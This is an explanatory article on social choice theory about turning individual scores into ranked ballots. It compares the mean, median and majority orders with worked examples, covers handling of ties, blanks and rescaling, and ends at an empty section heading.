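# Turning scores into ranked ballots: how the mean, the median and majority comparisons change the order

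## Scores, rankings and ranked elections

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' opinions into one decision. The two main ways for members to state their opinions are scoring and ranking. A member who scores gives each option a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. A member who ranks lists the options in order of preference, without showing how far apart they are. Groups often collect scores and then need a ranking, for example to set priorities or to cast the group's vote in an election that accepts only ranked ballots. The same scores can produce different rankings, and different winners, depending on the calculation used to convert them.

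### What a score holds that a ranking lacks

Converting scores to a ranking keeps their order but loses the distances between them and their level on the scale. A voter who scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 and another who scores them at 10, 1 and 0 both rank A first, B second and C last, although the first likes B almost as much as A and the second likes it little more than C. A voter who gives 10, 9 and 8 likes all three options and one who gives 2, 1 and 0 likes none of them much, but they submit the same ranked ballot. Converting verbal grades to a ranking loses information in the same way. Michael Morreau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), gives the example of one person who calls A good and B merely acceptable and another who calls A good and B terrible, both of whom rank A above B.

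Turning scores into rankings loses information. A voter can score three options in 1,331 ways on a scale of 0 to 10, but can rank them in only 13 ways if ties are allowed and six if they are not.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the scores are for. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) examines it for statistical estimation, using Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a model's unknown quantities. In the paper's model of how people rate things, replacing ratings on a scale of three or more levels with the rankings they imply loses information about every one of those quantities, even if the rankings keep all the ties.

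*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) explains distortion, the more telling measure for elections. Suppose each option would cost each voter something, but the people counting the votes see only rankings. The distortion of a voting rule is the total cost of the option it picks, divided by the total cost of the best option, in the worst case that fits the rankings. If the costs behave like distances on a map, no rule without a random element can guarantee a ratio below 3, and the best known rules guarantee exactly 3. For example, suppose ten people must choose between two sites for a library, A and B, a kilometre apart. Five live at B, and the other five live about halfway between the sites, slightly nearer to A. The rankings split five to five, so they give no reason to reject A. Yet building at A means about 7.5 kilometres of walking in total, roughly three times the 2.5 kilometres for B.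 This is a worst case, and most electorates will do better, but no method of counting the rankings could have revealed the difference, though scores might have.

Scores can also lose preferences that a ranked ballot would record. Someone who finds A slightly better than B may give both a 1 on a scale of 0 to 2. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) models this with users who differ in the threshold at which they give a higher rating, so a user's ratings put two items in order only if that user's threshold falls between them.

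Scores may also reflect something other than preference. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, point out that a judge may dislike a wine and still grade it high on its merits. Turning scores into a ranking assumes that members prefer the options they score higher, which is safe only if they scored by preference.

### One voter's ranking and one group's ballot

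Two different jobs go under the name of turning scores into rankings, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One task is to turn each voter's scores into a ranking. A voter who scores A at 7, B at 4 and C at 9 ranks them C, A, B. Each option has only one score from that voter, so no averaging is needed, and the only real difficulty is how to handle equal scores.

The other job is to make one ranked ballot for a whole group. Suppose a club of nine members has a delegate who casts a single ballot in a federation's election. The delegate has nine scores for every option and needs a rule for turning them into one order. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), a paper on how to choose among such rules, notes that the delegate can either turn each member's scores into a ranking and then combine the nine rankings, or combine the scores directly. The delegate can make majority comparisons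 from the rankings alone, but needs the original scores to compute means or medians.

### Mean, median and majority

The mean of an option's scores is their sum divided by the number of scores, so scores of 0, 1 and 5 have a mean of 2. According to Balinski and Laraki, practically everyone who combines grades uses the mean, though some juries first drop the highest and lowest grades. The mean order lists the options from highest mean to lowest.

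The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, so scores of 0, 1 and 5 have a median of 1. An even number of scores has two middle scores, and authors differ over whether to average them or take the lower one. The median order ranks the options by their medians and needs a stated rule for ties.

A majority comparison takes two options at a time. The option that more people score higher wins, regardless of how much higher they score it. People who score the two equally are not counted. If three people score A above B, two score B above A and four score them the same, A wins by three to two.

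A Condorcet winner is an option that wins its majority comparison against every other option. With three options, A is the Condorcet winner if it beats both B and C. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who worked on elections in the 1780s. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A, and a third ranks C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is called a majority cycle, and it can occur even though each voter's ranking is consistent. When the majority comparisons do put all the options in a consistent order, that order is called the majority order.

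### How elections count ranked ballots

A ranked ballot goes into a count, and the counts in use draw on different parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a convenient set of 21 ballots for four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Instant runoff, which many Americans know as ranked-choice voting, counts only the highest remaining name on each ballot. If no candidate has a majority of first places, officials remove the candidate with the fewest, pass those ballots to the next name on each, and repeat. Here D has no first places and is removed first, as would any candidate whom every voter ranked second. C, with six, is removed next. Those six ballots pass to B, who beats A by 13 to 8.

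The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses every place on the ballot. With four candidates, a first place is worth three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. The totals are 44 for B, 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D, so B wins again.

Condorcet methods use the ballots to compare every pair of candidates. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, and any Condorcet method elects C, who has fewer first places than either A or B. These methods can elect different candidates only when there is no Condorcet winner. Black's procedure, for example, then uses the Borda count. In an example of Condorcet's with 60 judges, which Balinski and Laraki reprint, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda totals are 69 for B, 58 for A and 53 for C, so Black's procedure would choose B.

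People still disagree about which of these counts is right. Condorcet's supporters say that a candidate who would beat every rival one on one is the natural and stable choice. Borda's supporters reply that margins matter. Here, B loses to C by a single vote, but all 21 voters put B above D. The result therefore depends both on how a group converts its scores into a ranked ballot and on how somebody then counts that ballot, which the group usually doesn't get to decide.

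### Arrow's theorem and the comparison of scores

It would be pleasant if one way of combining rankings were simply the correct one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a modest-looking list of requirements already rules out every candidate. The procedure must

- accept any combination of individual rankings, ties included;
- always return an order of the options, never a cycle;
- put one option above another if everybody does;
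- have no dictator, that is, no one person whose strict preferences always prevail; and
- decide the order of any two options from people's rankings of those two alone.

By Arrow's theorem, no procedure meets all five requirements when there are three or more options. Majority comparison fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the last requirement, as an example in Morreau's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows. One voter ranks A, B, C, D and two voters rank B, A, C, D, which gives B eight points and A seven. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B drops to six points and A wins, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

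Arrow deliberately restricted the theorem to rankings. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, since no one can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another person's opposite preference. Scores contain information that the theorem excludes. Median scores, for instance, satisfy all five requirements, restated for scores, whenever the number of people is odd. But using scores this way assumes that a 2 from one person means the same as a 2 from another.

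Brams and Potthoff (2015) illustrate the assumption with an example in *The Paradox of Grading Systems*. Three voters score A, B and C on a scale of 0 to 3. One gives (3, 0, 0), one gives (2, 3, 3) and one gives (0, 1, 1). A has the highest mean, 5/3 against 4/3 for the others, even though two of the three voters prefer both B and C to A. The voter who favours A uses the whole scale and puts A 3 points above B and C, while each of the other voters puts A only 1 point below them. The first voter may care three times as much, or the other two may just be cautious with numbers. If the first voter had given (1, 0, 0), which has the same ranking, A's mean would have fallen to 1 and A would have lost.

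Rankings avoid this problem because stretching or shifting a person's scores does not change that person's order. They do so by ignoring the strength of preferences, so a majority comparison counts a weak preference as much as a strong one. Means and medians depend on comparability in different ways. If one person adds a point to every score they give, the order by mean stays the same because it depends on the gaps between each person's scores, but the order by median may change because it depends on the levels.

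Theoretical results have settled how much the assumption matters. The economist Amartya Sen showed that numerical utilities can avoid an impossibility like Arrow's only if they are comparable between people. Morreau reached a similar result for verbal grades. If people may have very different thresholds for awarding them, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem much like Arrow's applies. Balinski and Laraki therefore insist that voters must share a "common language" of grades, such as the one wine judges and gymnastics juries have developed.

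Whether a given group has such a language is an empirical question. The purpose of the exercise also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports Sen's argument that a planner who must judge which outcome is best for society may be justified in comparing people's welfare, or even obliged to, while relying on rankings alone is easier to defend in a voting method. A group ballot fits neither case neatly, because its makers are both judging what their members want overall and casting a vote.

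### The nine-member example

The example used from here on also comes from Brams and Potthoff. Nine members of a group score three options, A, B and C, from 0 to 2. They form three blocs, and everyone in a bloc gives the same scores.

| Members | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mean order, the median order and the majority order each put a different option first.

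## Turning one voter's scores into a ranking

Each of the nine members gave two of the three options the same score, so sorting their scores produces nine rankings with ties. Two members put A and B joint first and C last, three put B and C joint first and A last, and four put A and C joint first and B last. If an election accepts only strict rankings, somebody has to decide what to do about the ties. Blank scores and tiny differences between scores raise similar questions when there are more options.

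A slightly longer ballot has all of these problems. Suppose a voter scores six options from 0 to 10 and leaves F blank.

| Option | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | blank |

### Sorting the scores

The basic step is to sort the scores from highest to lowest and give equal scores the same place. Here A and B share first place, C is third, D fourth and E fifth. Skipping second place after the tie is a common convention. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno, 2021) uses it to turn the scores 4.5, 5, 3, 2.7 and 3 into the places 2, 1, 3, 5 and 3.

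Replacing every score *s* on a voter's ballot with *f*(*s*) leaves the ranking unchanged if *f* always gives a larger result for a larger score. Candidates with different scores stay in the same order, and tied candidates stay tied. Stretching or shifting the scores therefore doesn't affect the ranking. Nor does squaring this voter's scores, which turns 8, 8, 7, 6 and 0 into 64, 64, 49, 36 and 0.

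Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno studied a 2007 student paper competition in which each judge scored and ranked the papers they had read. One judge gave a paper 9 out of 10 for its contribution to the field and another gave it 4.5, but both ranked it first.

Rounding, by contrast, can make unequal scores equal. Rounding the ballot above to the nearest multiple of five turns C's 7 and D's 6 into 5s, which creates a tie. A short scale has the same effect. A voter with only three possible scores (0, 1 and 2) for four options must give at least two of them the same score. Ties are common even when the scale has enough points to avoid them. If a voter gave five options random whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the chance of at least one tie would be about 66%. Real voters don't score at random, but they often use only part of the scale. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002), in *On the model dependence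 of majority preference relations*, note that people rating politicians from 0 to 100 favour multiples of 5 or 10 and overuse 50.

### Equal scores

The simplest way to handle a tie is to keep it, which adds no preference that the voter did not express. A and B share first place. In majority comparisons, the voter counts for neither when A is compared with B, but counts for both against C, D and E.

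Treating equal scores as a tie assumes that the voter has no preference between the options, which may be wrong. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the US National Institutes of Health, whose reviewers rate grant applications. Under its guidance, an overall rating of 5 can mean a project of high importance that has weaknesses, or one of moderate importance with few or none. A reviewer who gives a 5 to one application of each kind may well prefer one of them.

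The assumption can affect who wins. In approval voting, voters approve or disapprove of each candidate, which amounts to scoring on a two-point scale, so every ballot with three or more candidates contains a tie. Regenwetter and colleagues work through this set of 65 approval ballots:

| Candidates approved | Ballots |
|---|---|
| A only | 20 |
| B only | 10 |
| C only | 10 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 4 |
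| B and C | 5 |
| All three | 5 |
| None | 10 |

If voters are indifferent among the candidates they approve of, and among the rest, A beats B by 24 to 15 and C by 21 to 15, which makes A the Condorcet winner. Regenwetter and colleagues also try a model in which every voter has a full ranking in mind and approves of some number of candidates from the top. Under that model, C still beats B, but A ties with each of them. We can't tell from the ballots which model is right.

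A second way to handle a tie between A and B is to toss a coin to decide which ranks higher on the ballot. A computer can do this by adding a small random number to every score. If the scores are whole numbers, random amounts of less than half a point in either direction will break the ties without reversing a real difference. The tosses favour neither option on average, but a single set can easily favour one. If 100 voters tie A and B, there is more than a one-in-three chance that coin tosses will put one of them ahead by at least ten votes. Anyone who breaks ties this way should therefore repeat the draw for all voters many times to see how often the result changes.

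Breaking ties by alphabetical or list order is worse, because it would give A all 100 votes. It can also happen by accident, since many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order.

Asking the voter to rank the tied options is the only approach that adds information. On this ballot, the group only has to ask whether the voter prefers A or B. The voter has to be available to answer, and may say that they are indifferent. The group then still has to keep the tie or toss a coin, but it knows that the tie is genuine.

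### Missing scores

Blanks are harder to interpret. The voter may never have heard of F, may have no opinion of it, may dislike it too much to bother scoring it, or may have had a conflict of interest. The table shows the result of four ways of handling the blank, assuming the other voters' median score for F is 5.

| Treatment of F | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Place it last | A and B tied, C, D, E, F |
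| Leave it out | A and B tied, C, D, E |
| Fill in 5, the other voters' median for F | A and B tied, C, D, F, E |
| Fill in 7, the median of this voter's own scores | A and B tied, C and F tied, D, E |

Election researchers commonly place unrated options like F last, as Barbaro and Kurella (2025) do with unrated parties in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*. There is some evidence that voters mark down what they don't know. Brady and Ansolabehere found in US survey data that lack of knowledge about candidates affects voters' choices through indifference and risk aversion, which puts relatively unknown candidates at a disadvantage. But this doesn't justify putting F below E, because the voter considered E and gave it the lowest possible score, and may not have considered F at all.

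Leaving F out means the voter takes no part in any comparison involving F. This works well when blanks have nothing to do with an option's quality. In the student paper competition, each judge read between three and five of the 58 papers. Placing the unread papers last would have made each paper's result depend mainly on judges who had not read it. Leaving blanks out works less well when voters choose what to score. If only F's admirers score it, F will do better than it deserves.

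Filling in the other voters' median avoids both problems but depends on voters using the scale in the same way. Suppose this voter were harsher and halved every score, giving 4, 4, 3.5, 3 and 0. The ranking of A to E would stay the same, but a filled-in 5 would now put F first instead of fifth. Filling in the voter's own median avoids this. With an odd number of scores, the median is always one option's score, here C's, so F ties with C however harsh the voter is. But F then lands in the middle of every ballot where its score is filled in, whatever anyone thinks of it.

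Conversion software may have some of these choices built in. *Score-based Voting*, a tutorial for the Python election package VoteKit, demonstrates a function that converts one ballot at a time. The function keeps ties, so scores of 4 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C become a ranking with A and C tied for first and B next. However, VoteKit drops every score of 0 when it stores a ballot. One voter in the tutorial scores B at 2 and both A and C at 0, so that voter's ranking contains only B.

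On the six-option ballot, VoteKit would therefore leave both E and F unranked, and nobody could tell the lowest score from a blank. On a scale from −5 to +5, it would rank an option with a score of −1 but leave out one with a score of 0, even though the voter liked that one better. The remedy is to add the same number to every score before storing the ballot, 1 on a scale that starts at 0 or 6 on a scale that starts at −5. As shown above, this cannot change the ranking.

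### Small differences

The voter scored C at 7 and A at 8, but that one point may not reflect a preference. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that someone who rates one candidate 50 and another 55 might, a short time later, rate the first 60 and the second 50. The usual remedy is to set a threshold *t* and count the voter as preferring X to Y only if X's score exceeds Y's by more than *t*. A threshold of zero gives the ordinary ranking.

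There is evidence that people have such thresholds. Brady and Ansolabehere found that voters are indifferent between two candidates when the difference they perceive is below a certain size.

With a threshold of 1, A, B and C on the six-option ballot count as equal because none is more than a point above another, and C and D count as equal for the same reason. But A and B are two points above D, so the voter prefers both of them to D. Mathematicians call this pattern a semiorder. It does not fit on a ranked ballot, because tying all four options would erase the preference for A and B over D, and placing C above or below D would invent a preference. Majority comparisons can use the pattern as it stands because they take two options at a time. A threshold of 2 avoids the problem on this ballot, since A, B, C and D all tie, with E below them.

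With a threshold, the ranking again depends on how each voter uses the scale. If the harsher voter gives half of every score, A is only one point above D, and a threshold of 1 treats the two as tied, even though it would have kept the more generous voter's preference for A. Ideally each person would have their own threshold. According to the abstract of *Towards Meaningful Inferences From Attitudinal Thermometer Ratings*, whether two different scores amount to a preference depends on the size of that person's threshold. A group with one set of scores per member has no obvious way to measure those thresholds.

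Regenwetter and colleagues tested how much thresholds matter in practice, using National Election Studies surveys from four US presidential elections. People rated the three main candidates on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very warm). The researchers then worked out the majority order at different thresholds.

| Election | Majority order with a small threshold | Change at larger thresholds |
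|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Nixon, Humphrey, Wallace | None |
| 1980 | Carter, Reagan, Anderson | Reagan, Carter, Anderson above 30 points |
| 1992 | Clinton, Bush, Perot | None |
| 1996 | Clinton, Dole, Perot | Dole, Clinton, Perot from 50 to 84 points |

No threshold up to 30 points, equivalent to three points on a scale of 0 to 10, changed any of the four orders. That is far more than most people would attribute to carelessness. The changes at larger thresholds probably reflect strength of feeling more than error. In 1980, more respondents rated Carter above Reagan than the reverse, but Reagan led among those who rated the two more than 30 points apart.

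Individual preferences were much less stable. In the 1992 data, the mix of preferences in the sample changed dramatically with the threshold, but the majority order never changed. In *Behavioral Social Choice*, published four years after the article, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues report more broadly that different models can imply very different preferences from the same data, while the majority order is mostly unaffected. This is reassuring for a national survey, where individual changes can offset each other, but much less so for a group of nine, where one changed comparison can decide the result.

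### Do people rank options as they score them?

Even a careful conversion may not produce the ranking the voter would have given if asked. German opinion polls are a good test because they ask people both to rank their top three parties and to rate each party from −5 to +5. Barbaro and Specht (2021), in *Simple-majority rule and the size of the Bundestag*, used 36,689 responses from 2017 and found that the rankings "partially contradict" the ratings. They treated the stated rankings as more accurate, using them for the first three places and the ratings only for fourth to sixth.

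Barbaro, Kurella and Roth (2024), in *Electoral outcomes versus voters’ preferences*, used polls from 2021 to compare two rankings for each respondent, one built by Barbaro and Specht's method and the other from the ratings alone. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.83, and the middle half of respondents fell between 0.8 and 0.93. Six parties make 15 pairs, so one reversed pair gives a tau of 0.87 and two give 0.73. The typical respondent's two rankings therefore differed on about one or two pairs.

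The agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because both rankings use the same ratings to order the parties in the last three places, so three of the 15 pairs are bound to agree. Without those pairs, the average would be nearer 0.79. Barbaro and colleagues also found that 93.4% of respondents had at least one top party in common between the two rankings. This test is lenient, since someone who gave three parties the same top rating needed only one of them to match, yet about one person in 15 still gave their highest rating to none of the parties they ranked first. Barbaro and Kurella describe the correlation in the 2024 version of Barbaro and Specht's study as "very high", which seems fair for estimating what an electorate thinks, though even one reversed pair may matter on a single ballot.

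Some of these contradictions may not be mistakes. Gallo and colleagues cite psychological research in which people rank one thing above another after giving it a lower score. This can happen when they score each thing against others of its kind. For example, a reader might give a children's book a 9 and a novel an 8 but still prefer the novel.

Scores and comparisons also contain different amounts of random error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) analyse this mathematically in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, each item has a true quality *w*. When people score an item, they report *w* plus a random error. When they compare two items, they judge the difference in quality, again with a random error, and report only which item is better. Shah and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the qualities shrinks at the same rate for both methods as the number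 of answers grows, apart from constant factors, even though a score is a number and a comparison is a single yes or no. Which method is better therefore depends on how much error each answer contains.

In the same model, a comparison derived from two scores contains the errors of both. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. If A is truly one point better than B and σ is one point, the scores will put A ahead about 76% of the time. Asking the voter to compare A and B directly would give the right order 84% of the time if the error in that comparison had a standard deviation of one point, and 98% of the time if it were half a point. Converting scores is more accurate than asking directly only if direct comparisons are more than 1.4 times as noisy as scores. According to research cited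 by Gallo and colleagues, direct comparisons are probably less noisy than scores, because people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they score them separately.

### Scoring first, then ranking

Gallo and colleagues propose a "score, then rank" procedure for grant review, in which each reviewer scores proposals as usual and then ranks their top six. A full ranking would be more informative, but people find it difficult to rank a long list, and funders rarely need to know the exact order of the proposals they will reject.

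A statistical model called the Mallows-Binomial then combines the scores and rankings. It assigns each proposal a quality between 0, the best, and 1, the worst, and treats each reviewer's scores and ranking as two separate, imperfect readings of those qualities. The scores vary around the level that a proposal's quality implies. The rankings vary around the order of the qualities, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs of proposals it reverses from that order. The estimated qualities are the ones that best fit the scores and rankings together.

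In the first of Gallo and colleagues' invented examples, 16 judges score three proposals from 0 to 4, with 0 the best. Eight judges give them 0, 0 and 3, and the other eight give them 1, 1 and 3. The first two proposals have the same mean, 0.5, but all 16 judges rank the first above the second. The scores alone leave these two tied, and the rankings alone don't show that they are almost equal. The model uses both, and estimates qualities of 0.125, 0.125 plus one hundred-millionth, and 0.75, which puts the first proposal just ahead of the second.

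In that easy example, a much simpler rule, ordering by mean score and breaking ties by the stated rankings, would give the same order. The model is more useful when the information is incomplete. In the second example, 16 judges score eight proposals but rank only their top three. The mean scores leave three proposals tied for second place at 0.5, where a funder's cutoff might fall, and even partial rankings can help separate them. In the third example, judges' rankings contradict their own scores, which Gallo and colleagues say happens often in practice. The simpler rule would ignore such a contradiction, but the model takes both the scores and the rankings into account.

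A small group can use the procedure without the statistics by asking members to rank any options they scored equally. Each of the nine members has one tied pair, so one extra question per member would produce nine strict rankings, if everyone prefers one of their tied options to the other.

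## Ranking a group's options by mean score

A group that keeps its members' original scores can order the options by their means. The mean of option X is

mean(X) = (*s*₁(X) + *s*₂(X) + … + *s*ₙ(X)) / *n*

where *s*₁(X) is the first member's score for X, and so on, and *n* is the number of members. In the nine-member example, two members give A a 2 and seven give it a 1, so its total is 11 and its mean is 11/9, about 1.22. B and C both total 10, for a mean of 10/9, about 1.11. The mean order therefore puts A first, with B and C tied for second. A delegate who must cast a strict ballot still needs a rule for separating B and C.

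### What a point is worth

The difference between two options' mean scores equals the average difference between the scores each member gave them. For A and C, the differences add up as follows.

| Members | Score for A minus score for C | Total for the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +4 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A finishes one point ahead because two members' two-point gaps outweigh three members' one-point gaps. That is a good reason to rank A first only if a point means the same to all five of those members. The margin is also thin. If one of the three had given A a 0 instead of a 1, that member's ranking would have stayed the same, but all three options would have tied at 10/9.

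Ranking by mean also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. Squaring the scores turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 4. This doesn't change any member's ranking, but the totals become 20 for B, 16 for C and 15 for A, so A drops from first to last. A group that converts the grades "poor", "good" and "excellent" into numbers has to choose whether excellent counts as 2 or 4, because the words don't determine it.

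### Members who score two options equally

The four members who score A and C equally don't affect which of the two ranks higher. They could give both a 0 or both a 2, and A would still lead C by one point. Theorists call this property separability. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* lists a version of it, "independence of generally unconcerned individuals", among the conditions from which theorists have derived scoring methods. The property is appealing because it keeps people with no preference between two options from deciding which ranks higher, but the median order lacks it.

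Sprumont (2018), in *Ranking by rating*, uses "separable" differently, to mean that the order of two items does not depend on how the other items perform. The mean order has this property too, because scores for B don't enter the comparison of A and C. If the group rescales its members' scores first, members who score A and C equally still don't affect the order of those two, but scores for B may.

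### Rescaling each member's scores

Rescaling stretches each member's scores until the lowest is at the bottom of the scale and the highest is at the top. On a scale of 0 to 2, the formula is

new score = 2 × (score − member's lowest) / (member's highest − member's lowest)

The formula divides by zero for a member who gives every option the same score. That member's scores cannot affect the order, so the group can enter zeros instead. The two-member bloc already uses the whole scale, so the formula changes only the other seven members' scores.

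| Members | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 (was 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 (was 1) | 0 | 2 (was 1) |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 14 |

First place moves from A to C, although no member's ranking has changed.

The argument for rescaling is that it gives members equal influence. Before rescaling, each member of the two-member bloc could put two points between options, while everyone else put only one. Afterwards, every member's best and worst options are two points apart. This is fairer if the original gaps differed because of members' scoring habits.

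There is also a theoretical argument. Economists call adding up rescaled utilities "relative utilitarianism", and Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive it from conditions close to Arrow's. They require the group's preferences to be rational, to respect unanimous preferences and to treat all members alike. Two further conditions seem natural:

- preferences about options that are not available should not affect the order; and
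- removing an available option should not change the order of the rest.

Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions. If removing an option is allowed to change the order when that option was somebody's sole best or worst, the only rule left is to rescale everyone's utilities to the available options and add them. Relaxing the other condition in a similar way leaves only the rule of rescaling to every conceivable option. Both proofs apply only if there are enough conceivable options, at least 22 for a group of nine. They also concern utilities that reflect how people would choose between gambles, so they support rescaling a club's scores only as far as those scores resemble such utilities.

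The main objection to rescaling is that it erases real differences in how much people care. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under option X, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option Y, the fifth is cured and the other four get 1,000 toys each. If X and Y are the only options used for rescaling, one extra toy counts as much as a life, and X wins by four to one. Rescaling to only two options always turns the choice between them into a majority vote. Peitler and Schlag propose rescaling to a wider set that includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies. The extra toy then adds almost nothing to a child's score, and Y wins.

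A club's members rarely have a list of every conceivable option, but they can imagine the extremes. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2021), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, suggest that a voter who dislikes all the candidates might imagine an absolutely good candidate and an absolutely bad one, and place the real candidates between them. If members score this way, a member's low scores contain information, and the group should not adjust them.

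The other objection is that rescaled scores depend on which options are on the list. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noted in 1951 that adding or deleting dominated options can alter the result. An option is dominated if everyone likes some other option at least as much and somebody likes that other option more. Suppose someone adds option D to the nine-member example and all nine members give it a 0. The three members who scored A, B and C at 1, 2 and 2 now use the whole scale, so rescaling no longer lowers their 1 for A to 0. The rescaled totals become 15 for A, 14 for C, 10 for B and 0 for D, which puts A back in first place. Without rescaling, adding D leaves the totals of the other three unchanged.

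A change of opinion about one option can likewise reverse the order of two others. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one person's rescaled utilities for three options are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utilities become 1, 1/2 and 0, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3, though both people still rank those two options as they did before. This could happen if the first person's scores on a scale of 0 to 10 went from 10, 5 and 5 to 10, 5 and 0, with only the third option's score falling.

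### One strong score against four weak ones

Without rescaling, one member can outweigh several. In an example from Brams and Potthoff, five people score three options from 0 to 5. One gives A, B and C scores of 5, 0 and 0, and the other four each give 0, 1 and 1. A has a mean of 1 and B and C have means of 0.8, so A wins even though four of the five people prefer both B and C to A. One person can outweigh more people on a longer scale. A full-scale preference can outweigh nine opposing one-point preferences on a scale of 0 to 10, and 99 on a scale of 0 to 100.

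Defenders of the mean accept this result. If the scores are accurate, choosing A benefits one person greatly and the others lose little. Electowiki's *Score voting* reports that advocates of scoring say the Condorcet winner is not the socially ideal winner when the two conflict. The kindergarten example likewise sets four trivial gains against one enormous loss, and almost nobody would side with the majority there. Hillinger (2005), in *The case for utilitarian voting*, goes further, arguing that voting theory should be built on scores, which would make Arrow's theorem about rankings largely irrelevant.

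We know what is at stake in the kindergarten, but a score sheet gives us only numbers. Members who notice how much a 5 can affect the result also have a reason to exaggerate. Brams and Potthoff concede that one could blame the four members for giving their favourites only 1 out of 5, but they would still prefer approval voting, under which A loses by four to one. A also loses, by 20 points to 5, if the scores are rescaled. The defence is most convincing when a group has independent evidence that the stakes differ, for example if one member lives next to a proposed building site.

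### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean limits the effect of extreme scores. For each option, the group drops the same number of scores from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. In the five-person example, dropping the highest and lowest score for each option removes the 5, which leaves A with a mean of 0 and B and C with a mean of 1 each.

In the nine-member example, the result depends on how many scores the group drops.

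| Dropped from each end | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11/9 | 10/9 | 10/9 |
| 1 | 8/7 | 8/7 | 8/7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6/5 | 6/5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Dropping one score from each end produces a three-way tie. Dropping four from each end leaves only the middle score, so the last row is the median. A group that trims should decide how many scores to drop before anyone sees them, because a person who chooses the number afterwards can determine which option wins.

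Trimming also removes the mean's separability. With one score dropped from each end, A and C tie at 8/7. If the four members who score A and C equally had given both a 0 instead of a 1, A would have led by 5/7 to 4/7. The result changes because their scores affect which of the other members' scores the group drops. That may be acceptable on a jury, where an extreme score often comes from a biased or careless judge. In a club choosing what it wants, an extreme score may be a sincere strong preference, which trimming discards.

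### Totals, averages and blanks

If every member scores every option, totals and means give the same order. When members leave blanks, the two orders can differ sharply, because a total in effect counts a blank as 0, while a mean can leave it out.

Campaigners for scoring disagree about whether to count blanks as 0. In STAR voting, voters score candidates from 0 to 5 and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff. STAR Voting's *blank vs zero* defends counting blanks as 0, arguing that averages would give an unfair advantage to a little-known candidate with a few strong supporters. *Blanks (Xs)*, on the Center for Range Voting's website, takes the other side. It compares the problem to estimating the total of 5,000 dice when 4,000 have rolled under the couch, where the sensible estimate extrapolates from the 1,000 visible dice instead of counting the hidden ones as zeros. The comparison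 fails if an option is scored mainly by its admirers, as with option F earlier.

Minimum-response rules are a compromise. The Center for Range Voting proposes one in *Why the "quorum rule"*. That rule leaves blanks out of the average, but an option can win only if its total is at least half the highest total. Electowiki describes another, which divides an option's total by the number of people who scored it or by a bare majority of the voters, whichever is larger. With nine voters, the divisor is at least five.

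If a few of the nine members score a new option, D, at 2 and the rest leave it blank, D's rank among the four options depends heavily on the rule.

| Members who give D a 2 | Blanks count as 0 | Blanks left out | Left out, with half-total rule | Divide by at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Last | First | Cannot win | Last |
| 3 | Last | First | First | Second |
| 4 | Last | First | First | First |

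The half-total rule determines only which options can win, so a group that needs a whole ranking must also decide where to put an option that fails it. The second rule gives every option a number and is easier to use for a group ballot.

Members need to know the rule before they score, whichever rule the group uses. The Fedora Project, which develops a free operating system, held an election in which it added up the scores and counted blanks as zeros. Someone filed a complaint titled *"No opinion" option not available in voting tool*, and the person who replied pointed out that the rule had been on the ballot page.

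### How the choice of scale affects the result

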